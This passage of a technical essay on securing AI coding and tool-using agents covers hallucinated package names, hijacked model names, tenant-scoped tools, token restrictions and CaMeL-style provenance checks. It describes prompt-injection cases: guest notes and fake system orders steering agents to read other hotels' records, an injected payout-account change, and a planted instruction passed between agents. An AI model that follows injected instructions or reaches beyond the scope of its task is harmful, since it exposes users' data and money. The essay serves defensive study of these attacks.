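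The researchers also searched GitHub, where developers share source code, for projects that fetch models from Hugging Face, and checked each model's author. Thousands of projects, including some well-known ones, referred to a name that a stranger could register. This count covers exposed projects, some of which may have few users. Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, also offered several affected models.

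Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. This should catch most cases, but if the scan checks only whether the author's account exists, it could miss a name that a stranger registers between scans. Saraf and Balassiano also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no fix by either and wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

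Hugging Face could permanently retire deleted names, as Gmail does with old addresses. Unlike phone numbers, account names aren't scarce, so this would have few downsides. It wouldn't prevent every takeover, since a stranger can also get into an existing account by registering the lapsed domain of its owner's email address.

### Names that models invent

Programmers install *packages*, which are bundles of reusable code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes write code that requires packages that don't exist, an error researchers call *package hallucination*. Installing such a package fails unless someone has registered the invented name.

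Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement. They gave 16 models programming tasks based on popular Stack Overflow questions and on descriptions of popular packages, producing 576,000 code samples. They collected package names from any installation commands in the answers and asked each model which packages its code and the task required. Then they checked every name against lists of all PyPI and npm packages from January 2024.

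Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 440,445 (19.7%) weren't on the lists of registered packages. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the names they gave, and open-source models 21.7%. The true rates may be higher, because an invented name that somebody had already registered counted as real.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the tasks in April 2026 on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the names against the live registries that November. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented names. The lowest rate in 2024 was 3.59%, for GPT-4 Turbo, so the best commercial models had made no measurable progress in two years. The best open models had caught up with the commercial ones, and DeepSeek V3.2 had a rate of 4.8%.

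Small open models still hallucinate packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models.

| Models | Invented package names |
|---|---|
| Commercial, 2024 study | 5.2% |
| Open-source, 2024 study | 21.7% |
| Five leading models, 2026 | 3.6–5.0% |
| Eight small open models, 2026 (Python only) | 24.7% |

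The comparison over time is rough because Churilov took package names from the code and didn't ask the models for lists, and because a stricter check for false alarms lowered every model's rate by about a fifth compared with the paper's earlier versions. The models also couldn't look packages up, so an agent with access to the registry might do better. Models released since March might also do better.

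### Why a repeated name is worth registering

Suppose N people ask a model for help with a similar task. Let q be the chance that the answer contains a particular invented name, and i the share of people who then install what the answer recommends. Someone who registers that name can expect about

N × q × i

installations. With 1,000 people, of whom a fifth install the package, a name that appears in every answer brings 200 installations. A name that appears once in a thousand answers brings 0.2, so if models made up a new name every time, registering any one of them would be nearly pointless.

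Many invented package names recur. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. An attacker can run the same test to find the names that recur.

Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented, so someone who registered just one of them could reach customers of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. More than half differ by one character from the name of a real package. Outsiders can't register some of these, because they fall within an organisation's reserved names or PyPI prohibits them.

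People do install such packages. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado registered huggingface-cli, a name that models kept inventing, and uploaded a harmless package. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, though automated copying of the registry may account for some of them.

Attackers don't seem to be registering invented names quickly. Of the 2,282 in Churilov's study, someone had registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov had published the list of shared names by accident, and strangers registered them no more often than the others. (The test was small and would have missed a rise from 1% to anything less than about 10%.) But the models still recommend at least 23 names that hosted malware until the registries removed it.

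### When an agent does the installing

A programmer may look up an unfamiliar package name before installing the package, but an agent can install it immediately. The agent installs with the developer's permissions, often without asking, and Python packages can run code during installation. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) uses the term "install gap" for the lack of any check on a package's authenticity, name or version at this point.

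The same problem affects *skills*, which are instruction files that teach an agent a task. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, asked four models and eight agents to recommend skills for 15,000 requests. On average, 36.9% of the distinct names the agents gave matched no published skill. This figure counts each name only once, so it isn't comparable with the package rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its most common invented name in an average of 7.8 out of 10 runs.

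Agents can also get a project's title right but its owner wrong. A project's full name on GitHub includes both, but people tend to mention only the title. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that models supplied the wrong owner 92% of the time for recently popular projects, though they tested only about ten.

### Checking that the name exists

Checking that a package exists before installing it, as is usually advised, detects an invented name only until someone registers it. The check also does not detect when a real name belongs to something other than the intended package.

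Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of a model that recommends tabula for extracting tables from PDF files, when the right package is tabula-py. The tabula package formats tables as plain text, has nothing to do with PDFs and had its last release in 2012. Small models that people run on their own computers often make this kind of mistake. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) used an automatic classifier to flag 179 suspicious package names from these models, and about half of them were on PyPI.

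Most of the agents in Yuan and colleagues' study could search the web and had instructions to do so first. Searching didn't help much, because many of the invented names were ordinary phrases or the names of well-known products, such as visual-studio-code. A search for that name finds many pages about the product, but none that show a skill by that name exists.

Asking the model to check its own answer gives mixed results. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could tell real packages from invented ones more than 75% of the time. Yuan and colleagues measured 51% accuracy for skills, which is about chance.

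### Asking for exact contents

The clinic can avoid the stranger's model by using a *cryptographic hash function* to specify the contents it wants as well as the name. The function turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and if the function is sound, nobody can feasibly produce a different file with that string. SHA-256, a widely used function, turns the text "hello world" into a string that starts with b94d27b9, and "Hello World" into one that starts with a591a6d4.

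Let h be the hash that the clinic recorded when it tested the model, and x the file that arrives later. The software loads x only when

H(x) = h.

Hugging Face keeps its models in Git, which gives each saved version a *commit ID*, a hash that covers the files and their history. A request can include a "revision", which the *Hub Python Library documentation* defines as a branch name, a tag or a commit ID. Only the commit ID fixes the contents. A branch such as "main" is another name that Hugging Face has to look up, and a request without a revision gets the latest version of main, according to *Download files from the Hub*.

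Suppose the clinic tests the model in March and records the commit ID 4f9a1c and a file hash that starts with 83d0. (Both are invented, and real commit IDs are longer.) SmileLab deletes its account in June, and the stranger registers the name in July.

| The clinic asks for | March | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| smilelab/cavity-finder | SmileLab's model | Error | **The stranger's model** |
| The same, revision "main" | SmileLab's model | Error | **The stranger's model** |
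| The same, revision 4f9a1c | SmileLab's model | Error | Error |

The last request fails in July because the stranger's model has no version 4f9a1c. If the stranger had saved SmileLab's files and uploaded them with their full history, that version would exist again, but it would contain SmileLab's original model.

The file hash also works if the clinic requests the model by name alone. In July the name resolves, the download succeeds and the software has permission to load the file. But the new file's hash starts with c27b, and the one the clinic recorded starts with 83d0, so the software discards the file. The recorded hash lets the clinic check the files itself, whereas with a commit ID it relies on Hugging Face to send the files that belong to that commit.

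Either way, the clinic has no model from June onwards. Saraf and Balassiano therefore advise companies to scan any model they depend on for harmful code and then keep their own copy.

### Updates and the first choice

A fixed hash rejects good changes along with bad ones. If SmileLab had repaired a security flaw in April, a clinic that accepted only the March files would have missed the repair, which it would have received by requesting the files by name. Fixed hashes are more work to maintain for packages, because most packages install others, and each of those needs its own hash and updates.

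*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) recommends fixing the version and changing it only through a controlled process. A program could watch for new releases and published flaws, and a person or a set of tests could approve each update before the clinic records the new hash. The paper gives the same advice for models that customers use over the internet, where "gpt-4o" may refer to a newer model next month but "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" should not. The dated name gives less assurance than a hash because customers never receive the files and must trust the provider not to change them.

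Letting a language model choose package versions is risky. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) found that when models wrote version numbers into their code, 37% to 56% of tasks, depending on the model, included at least one version with a publicly known vulnerability. Pinning those versions would preserve the vulnerabilities.

A hash can't correct a wrong first choice either. If an agent needs to read PDFs but installs tabula, which can't read them, and records its hash, every later installation will match the wrong package. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* proposes a fixed program that checks a package's name, source and version before any of its code runs. A company could give that program a list of approved packages with their hashes, let the agent install anything on the list, and have a person decide on additions. That would slow the agent down whenever it needed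 a new package, but most projects reuse the same ones.

The person adding tabula-py to the list could get the name from the project's own documentation, which is usually better evidence than a model's suggestion but can also be wrong. Many websites now publish instructions for AI agents in a file named llms.txt. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that in August 2026 researchers found that such files on 120 domains referred to names nobody had claimed. According to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026), the researchers registered a package under one of these names, and within an hour a Fortune 500 company's coding agent had contacted their server. Before approving tabula-py, the person should also try it on a PDF, using a computer that holds nothing valuable.

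## Removing the customer's identifier from the tool

A company can list approved packages before its agent starts work. But if it keeps many customers' records in one database, it has to decide on every request whose records the agent may read.

Suppose a software company serves hotels, and each hotel is a tenant. A program that needs the reservations for hotel 17 calls get_reservations(hotel_id=17). Let E(p) be the set of tenants that principal p is entitled to, and t the tenant in the request. The service returns t's records only when

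t ∈ E(p).

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) explains why this common check is safe for ordinary programs. The source code fixes how the program chooses hotel_id, for example from a menu the user clicked. An attacker would have to change the code or steal a credential to make the program request hotel 18 instead.

With an agent, a language model writes the hotel_id after reading everything in its context, some of which strangers may have written. For instance, a guest can add a note to a booking. If the note contains an instruction to fetch hotel 18's figures, the agent may follow it, and the check will pass if the agent's user also manages hotel 18.

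### What a steered agent can reach

If text can steer the agent's choice of tenant, the records within reach are

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over every t in E(p),

where Rows(t) means tenant t's records. In other words, the limit is everything the user is entitled to, however small the task.

Suppose an operator is entitled to 40 hotels with 2,000 guest records each, and asks the agent a question about hotel 17. The answer needs at most 2,000 records. A steered agent can ask for each hotel in turn, and the service will approve all 40 requests:

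40 × 2,000 = 80,000 records.

When a guest's note causes this, the agent is a confused deputy in the strict sense. The guest has no right to hotel 18's records, but the agent has the operator's right to them, and the note names the hotel. The guest gains nothing unless the agent also sends the records somewhere, such as in a reply to the guest. The check also passes if the agent mixes up two of the operator's hotels.

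Baig and colleagues call a program in this position a *stochastic deputy*. It meets three conditions:

- It has authority over more than the current request needs, and it selects what to use.
- Its selection isn't guaranteed to be correct, and the same input can lead to different selections.
- Instructions and data reach it through the same channel.

Telling the agent to stay with hotel 17 is a weak remedy under the third condition, because that instruction is only more text alongside the guest's note. Under the second condition, an agent that passes 1,000 tests probably fails rarely but could still fail on the next request. Filters that detect hostile text can also fail. If a filter misses 1% of hostile notes and 500 arrive in a year, about five will reach the agent.

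### Taking the choice away

Baig and colleagues therefore remove the argument. In their design, a request works like this:

1. The operator signs in, and an identity service issues a signed token that lists the operator's hotels.
2. The agent calls get_reservations(status, date_from, limit), which has no argument for a hotel.
3. The tool server verifies the token's signature and takes the list of hotels from the token alone.
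4. A layer below the tools adds a filter for those hotels to every database query.

AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* describes a similar arrangement, in which the tool server uses the customer's identity to obtain credentials that cover only that customer's resources.

The agent can no longer ask for a hotel outside the token, and programmers don't have to remember to add the check to every new tool. But the design's formal guarantee is only that every record returned belongs to some tenant in E(p). For the operator with 40 hotels, that still allows the same 80,000 records as before. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the design confines the agent to the hotels the user is entitled to access, not necessarily to the one the user had in mind.

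To reduce the reach to one hotel, the credential has to cover only that hotel:

| Hotels the credential covers | Can the agent name a hotel? | Records within reach |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | Yes, and the service checks it | 80,000 |
| All 40 | No | 80,000 |
| Hotel 17 | Yes, and the service checks it | 2,000 |
| Hotel 17 | No | 2,000 |

So the narrower credential provides most of the protection in this example. Removing the argument still helps, because the agent can't pass the wrong customer identifier and programmers don't have to remember to check it.

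When a tool must work on one of several hotels, someone still has to choose hotel 17. Baig and colleagues have the agent select it through an earlier tool that lists the user's hotels, and the server checks the selection. Text can steer that selection too, which brings back the original problem. It would be safer for the operator to pick the hotel from an ordinary menu, outside the conversation, and for the identity service to issue a token for that hotel alone.

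### Two spellings of one hotel

Software can misread a token even when the token is signed. In this system, the token lists groups with names such as /tenants/42/manager, and the server extracts the number. During development, Baig and colleagues found that their digit-matching pattern accepted digits from any script. In Python, the pattern \d matches the Devanagari digits ४२ as well as 42, and int() converts both to the number 42.

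An administrator would see /tenants/42/manager and /tenants/४२/manager as two different groups, but the server gave members of either one access to hotel 42. This is the reverse of the case of the two Annas, because two names that looked different led to the same hotel.

The repaired code accepts only the digits 0 to 9 and rejects leading zeros, so /tenants/042/manager fails too. Each hotel's identifier now has only one valid spelling. The server rejects a malformed entry instead of skipping it, because skipping it would silently remove some of a user's access and look like an ordinary bug.

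Even a correct hotel number can lead to another hotel's data. A reservation at hotel 17 contains a customer ID, which the database uses to find the guest's name and phone number. If the guest stayed at hotel 18 first, the customer record may belong to hotel 18, and a filter on reservations alone would let it through. In the most affected link between two tables, 15.72% of rows pointed to another tenant's record, and every such record that the researchers inspected held a name and a phone number. The design therefore filters every table with tenant data that a query uses.

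### The experiment

Baig and colleagues tested the idea with a user who was entitled to three hotels and was working in one of them. They ran 373 trials across eight model configurations, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three versions of GPT-5.6. The agents reached the tools through either a command line or the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.

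There were three versions of the tool, which the paper calls arms:

- **A.** The agent supplies a hotel_id, and the server checks that the user is entitled to that hotel.
- **B.** The tool has no hotel_id, and the hotel comes from the session.
- **C.** The tool is the same as in A, but the agent has a standing instruction never to fetch another hotel's data.

In some trials, the user asked for another hotel's figures to prepare a comparison. The researchers judged the outcome by the server's log, not by the agent's account of what it had done.

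| | A: checked argument | B: no argument | C: argument and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with the comparison request | 41 | 56 | 33 |
| Trials in which the tool returned another hotel's data | 26 | 0 | 0 |

In arm A, 26 agents tried to read the other hotel's data, and the server allowed all 26. The other 15 trials used GPT-5.6, which declined every time. In 12 of the 56 arm B trials, the agent bypassed the design because the test had stored the scope where the agent could change it. A real system therefore needs a cryptographically signed scope that the agent can't alter. The company's deployed server does use signed tokens, and it refused all seven kinds of missing or altered credential that the researchers tried, but they didn't test whether it accepted a valid one.

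The result of 26 out of 26 follows from the set-up, because the user was entitled to all three hotels and a correct check had to pass. The figure of 26 out of 41, which measures how often the agents tried, could have been different.

It is also debatable whether those 26 reads were leaks. The manager had the right to see the figures for all three hotels and may well have wanted to compare them. The paper counts any read of data from outside the hotel the user is working in as a leak. Arm B prevents legitimate comparisons along with illegitimate reads, so the manager would have to open a session for each hotel and combine the figures by hand.

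The trials with hostile text are better evidence of a confused deputy. In arm A, a message disguised as an order from the system obtained another hotel's data in 37 of 66 trials, and an instruction hidden in a guest's note did so in 9 of 66. The same texts failed in all 108 trials in arms B and C.

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro each followed the fake order in all 18 trials, while the GPT-5.6 models followed it in none of 15. Gemini 3.1 Pro also followed the guest's note half the time. A company that relied on its model to refuse could therefore become more or less safe just by changing models.

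The instruction in arm C appears to have worked. Claude fetched the other hotel's data in all 18 comparison trials without the instruction and in none of the 18 with it. The other 15 trials in arm C used GPT-5.6, which had declined even without the instruction. Arm C had no failures in 33 trials, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

Arm B removes the hotel_id argument and also limits the server to the session's hotel, while in arm A the server accepts any of the user's three hotels. The experiment didn't include a version that kept hotel_id but checked it against the session's hotel. That version should also have refused every request for another hotel. So the experiment supports limiting a session to one hotel, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from removing the argument.

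### What the company was running

Three of the paper's four authors work for Fandaqah, which operates the system they measured. They are frank about its weaknesses. The most important is that it applied the filter in the weaker of two possible places.

In the stronger version, the database does the filtering. The tool server's account can read only filtered views of the tables, so a query that bypasses the filter gets an error. In the weaker version, one module of the company's own software adds the filter, and the account it uses can read everything. A programmer who forgets to use the module's query builder still gets an error, but code that connects to the database without the module can read every tenant's records.

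Fandaqah ran the weaker version because the stronger one requires changes to the live database, which need separate approval. The researchers tried the stronger version only on a local copy.

The filter can also be slow. A database normally uses an index to go straight to hotel 17's rows, but some ways of comparing each row with a list of permitted hotels force it to go through the whole index. On a large table, with three permitted hotels, one such query took 5.8 seconds. It took 0.1 seconds when the researchers turned the list into a small temporary table and matched it against the index. The faster form helps only on tables that have an index by hotel, which about a fifth of the audited tables lacked.

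That fast query belongs to the stronger version, which took 1.5 seconds with 20 hotels. The deployed version took about 0.45 seconds for three hotels and 1.1 seconds for ten. At 15 hotels the database switched to a different search method, and the time jumped to 10 seconds. It was about the same at 30, so the operator with 40 hotels could expect to wait at least 10 seconds for each such query. Baig and colleagues blame a missing index for most of the delay, but they couldn't add one to test this.

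Another drawback is the delay added by guarding against a stale scope. Services usually keep database connections open and reuse them, because opening one takes time. But in this design the connection stores the list of permitted hotels. If the software reused a connection without resetting the list, the next user would get the previous user's hotels, and nothing in the log would look wrong. Fandaqah therefore opens a new connection for every request, which added 0.64 seconds over the private network the researchers used. They now think reusing connections and resetting the list each time is worth reconsidering.

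### A token for one service

Suppose the operator's agent uses a calendar service as well as the hotel service. If the hotel service accepted tokens meant for the calendar, a dishonest calendar service could use the agent's token to read reservations.

*Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707), a proposed internet standard by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, describes a way to prevent this. A program requesting a token can put the address of the service where it will use the token in a field called `resource`. The authorization server, which issues the tokens, can then restrict the token to that address.

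Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires this of programs that implement its authorization rules:

1. The agent's software requests a token with the resource https://mcp.example.com, the address of the hotel company's MCP server.
2. The authorization server issues a token for that address.
3. The MCP server checks that the token is for its own address and rejects any that isn't.

The coverage has gaps because MCP makes authorization optional and, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes, the restriction depends on support from the authorization server. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication.

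Even when everything works, the token doesn't determine which hotel's records the agent reads. Campbell and colleagues distinguish the resource, which is where the token works, from the scope, which is what kind of access it gives. If S is the set of scopes in a token and V the set of services, the token's rights are every pairing of the two:

S × V.

For the operator's agent, S might contain only "read reservations" and V only the hotel service. That makes one pair, and no hotel appears in it. The agent can send the token with hotel_id=17 or hotel_id=18, and it is equally valid for both. Dantuluri and Sundi reach the same conclusion from the specification. They credit MCP with partial protection against the reuse of stolen tokens, but rate it as vulnerable to confused deputies. (They work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents' access.)

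RFC 8707 offers a partial answer by advising services with several tenants to include the tenant in the address. If hotel 17 had the address https://hotels.example.com/17/, a token for that address would work only for hotel 17, as in the last two rows of the table of credentials. Railway's project tokens are similarly limited to one environment each.

The company would have to give each hotel its own address and check tokens against it. An agent that held all 40 tokens could still use the wrong one, which is Gallo's case of the right token for the wrong request. Hotel 17's token also covers every reservation there, so the agent could still cancel the wrong guest's reservation.

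### When the argument has to stay

The company can remove hotel_id because the session can supply it, but a tool that cancels reservations must still take the reservation number as an argument, because choosing the reservation is part of the task. The software has to check arguments like this at each call.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found that popular software for building agents doesn't do this by default. The audit covered the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer decide which tools an agent may use, but none checks by default whether the agent may use a tool with particular values. The "capability gate" of the title is the choice of tools, which isn't a capability in Hardy's sense.

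One example is a shop whose agent can change the bank account that receives its income. The shop's own account is acct_MERCHANT_001, but an attacker's text leads the agent to call update_payout_account with acct_ATTACKER_999. The agent is allowed to use the tool, and the value is a properly formed account number. Mellafe Zuvic ran this call through LangChain's standard code with a simulated shop, and the payout account changed.

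Developers can add their own checks, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't describe the gap as a flaw in any one product. Dantuluri and Sundi separately found the same gap in LangGraph by running a scripted agent.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a fixed program that examines each call before it runs. It asks:

- Is this tool on the operator's list?
- Is each restricted value, such as the account, in its permitted set?
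- Is any amount of money an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling?
- Does a call that needs one carry a key that stops the same payment from going through twice?

ScopeGate refuses the call if any answer is no or if the check itself fails. The permitted values must come from the operator, never from a model's output, because an attacker whose text steers the agent could otherwise add their own account to the list.

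In tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized calls from an AI attacker that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the program and the prepared attacks, so other attackers might find gaps. The prepared attacks did expose a mistake in an early version, which checked whether the payment amount was greater than the ceiling. When the amount was NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", the check returned "false" and the payment went through. As with the digits in the hotel tokens, the rule was correct but the code misread the value.

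Both designs fail in the same way when the permitted set is too large. If ScopeGate's list for hotel_id held all 40 hotels, a steered agent could still read all 80,000 guest records. A shop with two verified bank accounts could have its income sent to the wrong one. The operator can usually solve this for a hotel by narrowing the list to one entry. But a cancellation tool must accept any of the hotel's current reservations, so its list stays long.

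*ToolFence* (2026) adds evidence about where arguments like these came from. Its software labels each value as coming from the user, a tool's output or the agent itself, and passes the labels to a language model that acts as judge. A reservation number typed by a receptionist counts in favour of the cancellation, while the judge is instructed to treat a number the agent made up as a reason to refuse.

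## Send Bob the document: tracking where an address came from

In ToolFence, a language model weighs where each argument came from. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses ordinary code for this. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and identify the document.

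The agent has to find four things:

| The user's words | What the agent has to find | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "our last meeting" | One file of notes | The newest notes are from another meeting |
| "Bob" | One person | Two Bobs attended |
| Bob's email | One address | Bob has changed jobs, or someone edited the notes |
| "the document he requested" | One file | Two files have the same title |

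A sensible plan is to open the notes, extract the address and the title, fetch the document and send it. The agent can carry out every step correctly and still send the document to the wrong address. If a stranger can edit the notes and replaces Bob's address with their own, the agent sends them a document that it could open and they couldn't. That is close to a confused deputy in the strict sense. If the notes list an address that Bob no longer uses, the agent makes the same mistake, but nobody has exploited its authority.

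### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, with one model to plan and another to read. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, CaMeL adds a program that keeps track of the data:

1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a short program. It never sees the notes, so nothing in them can change the plan.
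2. A *quarantined* model reads the notes and returns the address and the title. It can't call any tools.
3. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary code, runs the program and records which values each new value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, a rule that allows or refuses the call. It can also put the question to the user.

A simplified program for Bob's document might be:

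```
notes = find_latest_notes()
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_reader("Find the document Bob asked for", notes)
file = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

The two models alone wouldn't stop the stranger, because the quarantined model would return the stranger's address and the program would send the document there. Willison credits the DeepMind paper with finding this flaw in the 2023 design.

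CaMeL calls the interpreter's records "capabilities", but they are labels on data, not the unforgeable references that operating systems use. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label. *Sources* record where a value came from, and *readers* record who may see it.

In the program above, `notes` comes from a file that other people can edit, so it is untrusted. `address` comes from `notes`, so it is untrusted too, even if it is correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows this with a similar program and an email containing a hidden instruction. The program sent the right message, but the recipient's address was still labeled untrusted.

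The policy therefore needs some other reason to accept the address. Let T be the set of addresses the user has approved, and R(f) the set of addresses whose owners may read file f. A strict policy could send f to address a without asking only when

a ∈ T and a ∈ R(f).

Otherwise, the interpreter asks the user. The results would be:

| What the agent found in the notes | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
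| Bob's approved address and the right file | Send | Correct |
| The stranger's address | Ask | Safe if the user reads the question |
| Bob's new address, not yet approved | Ask | Correct once the user agrees |
| Bob's approved address and a wrong file that he may read | **Send** | Wrong document |
| Another Bob's approved address and a file he may read | **Send** | Wrong person |

The policy keeps the document from people who shouldn't have it, but it doesn't establish that the agent picked the Bob or the document the user meant. It also can't distinguish Bob's new address from the stranger's, so the user has to check. The DeepMind paper, which Willison quotes, concedes that people must write and maintain these policies, and that they tire of frequent questions.

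### The cost in completed tasks

The DeepMind researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the test environment that Lilienthal and Hong also used. According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), almost no attacks succeeded and task performance was comparable. Other researchers have since measured a much greater loss of task performance.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, ran all 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks and 27 attacks on five models. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed. (PACT is the paper's own system.)

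| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed between a third and a half fewer tasks than the undefended agents. Those agents already resisted 89% to 96% of the attacks, so CaMeL prevented only one to three more out of 27. Testing against a fixed set of attacks probably understates its benefit, though, because its main advantage is that rewording an attack doesn't help the attacker change the plan.

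*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff using CaMeL's released code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that, in runs with the model MiniMax-M2.7, the program usually retrieved the information and then stopped. An agent that finds Bob's document but never sends it can't send it to an attacker, so a low attack success rate can partly reflect unfinished work.

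Planning is hard because the privileged model has to write the whole program before anyone opens the notes. If the notes say that Bob wants "the same file as last time", the program may have no step for that. The model also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add those formats to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results.

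They also found that CaMeL reduced stronger models' performance less. On 112 professional tasks, in which one agent delegates work to four others, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. But they ran CaMeL without any policies, so these figures don't include the refusals and questions that a check on Bob's address would add.

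### Extending the check

PACT gives each argument a role. For instance, a web page may supply the body of an email but not its recipient. Fan and colleagues say that CaMeL instead checks a call as a whole. That seems a little unfair, since a CaMeL policy can check the recipient separately, as in Willison's example.

PACT ranks sources by trust, and a value made from several sources gets the lowest rank among them. If τ stands for trust, then

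τ(address) = min(τ(request), τ(notes)).

The notes are less trusted than the user's own words, so a contract that requires the user's level of trust for a recipient would block Bob's address. PACT can make an exception if a trusted procedure, such as a lookup in the company directory, confirms the address. The labels also have to be right. When PACT assigned them automatically for 20 real tools, it got 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the sources right.

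Nikolaou and colleagues do part of the check before the program runs. Their software looks for any path through the program that breaks a rule. In one of their examples, the program takes Bob's address from a chat channel and sends a message to it. Under a rule against untrusted recipients, the software can reject this program before the agent calls any tools, and it reports the path that broke the rule to the privileged model. The model could then write a program that looks Bob up elsewhere. Checks that depend on the actual address still have to wait until the program runs.

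CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. Each agent ran CaMeL separately. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address:

1. The database agent returned the records, and its planner never saw the instruction.
2. The coordinating agent had the records summarised and put the summary into its request to the notification agent.
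3. The notification agent's planner treated that whole request as its user's words, planted instruction included, and added a step that emailed the data outside.

Their fix splits each request into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output, and the next agent's planner never receives the data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the fix. On the professional tasks, the fix lowered performance by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

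Agents that operate a screen are even harder to secure. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance. Their planner had to anticipate whatever might appear on the screen, so its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent would click it while following a valid plan.

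### When the trusted source is wrong

All of these systems check whether a value came from a trustworthy source. Surapani and colleagues recommend deciding whether to allow each call by checking both who delegated authority to whom and where the content came from. Both records can be in order and the document can still go to the wrong address, because the company directory may list two Bobs, or one Bob at an address he gave up last year.

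*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested this on 50 legitimate tasks and 50 tool calls whose wrong value came from trusted internal material. In one of these calls, the user asked the agent to write to "my manager", and the agent took the legal team's address from the directory.

| Check | Wrong calls it let through | Legitimate tasks it allowed |
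|---|---|---|
| Source only | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| CaMeL-style | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| IntentFlow, the paper's system | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The CaMeL-style check, a simplified imitation, requires the exact value to appear in the user's request, so it would refuse "send Bob the document", which contains no address. IntentFlow also compares the value with what the user asked for, but it first looks up phrases such as "my manager" in a directory that the researchers compiled by hand.

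Its perfect score depends on that directory and on the test supplying a correct statement of what the user wanted. If the entry for Bob were out of date, IntentFlow would approve his old address and might block his new one. It also accepts any fragment of the user's request as something the user wrote, so a request that mentions manager@company.com would authorize ager@company.com.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) describes AuthGraph, a system that also compares values. In one case, a user asked an agent to add a star to the code project emmajohnson/linear_algebra_operation, and an attacker steered it to trustme/awesome_literature. The value was labeled as coming from the user, but AuthGraph caught the mismatch because the user had given the project's exact name. A request that only names "Bob" gives AuthGraph much less to compare. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) quotes AuthGraph's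 developers as admitting that the source check passes if an attacker changes the data in the expected source.

### Private names for exact references

IntentFlow's directory resembles a *petname* system. A petname is a private name that a user gives to an exact reference, such as "Mom" for a phone number. Lemmer-Webber, Miller and colleagues, in *Petnames*, point out that a phone's contact list already works much like this. They distinguish petnames from names that other people supply:

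| Kind of name | Who chose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Petname | The user | Bob |
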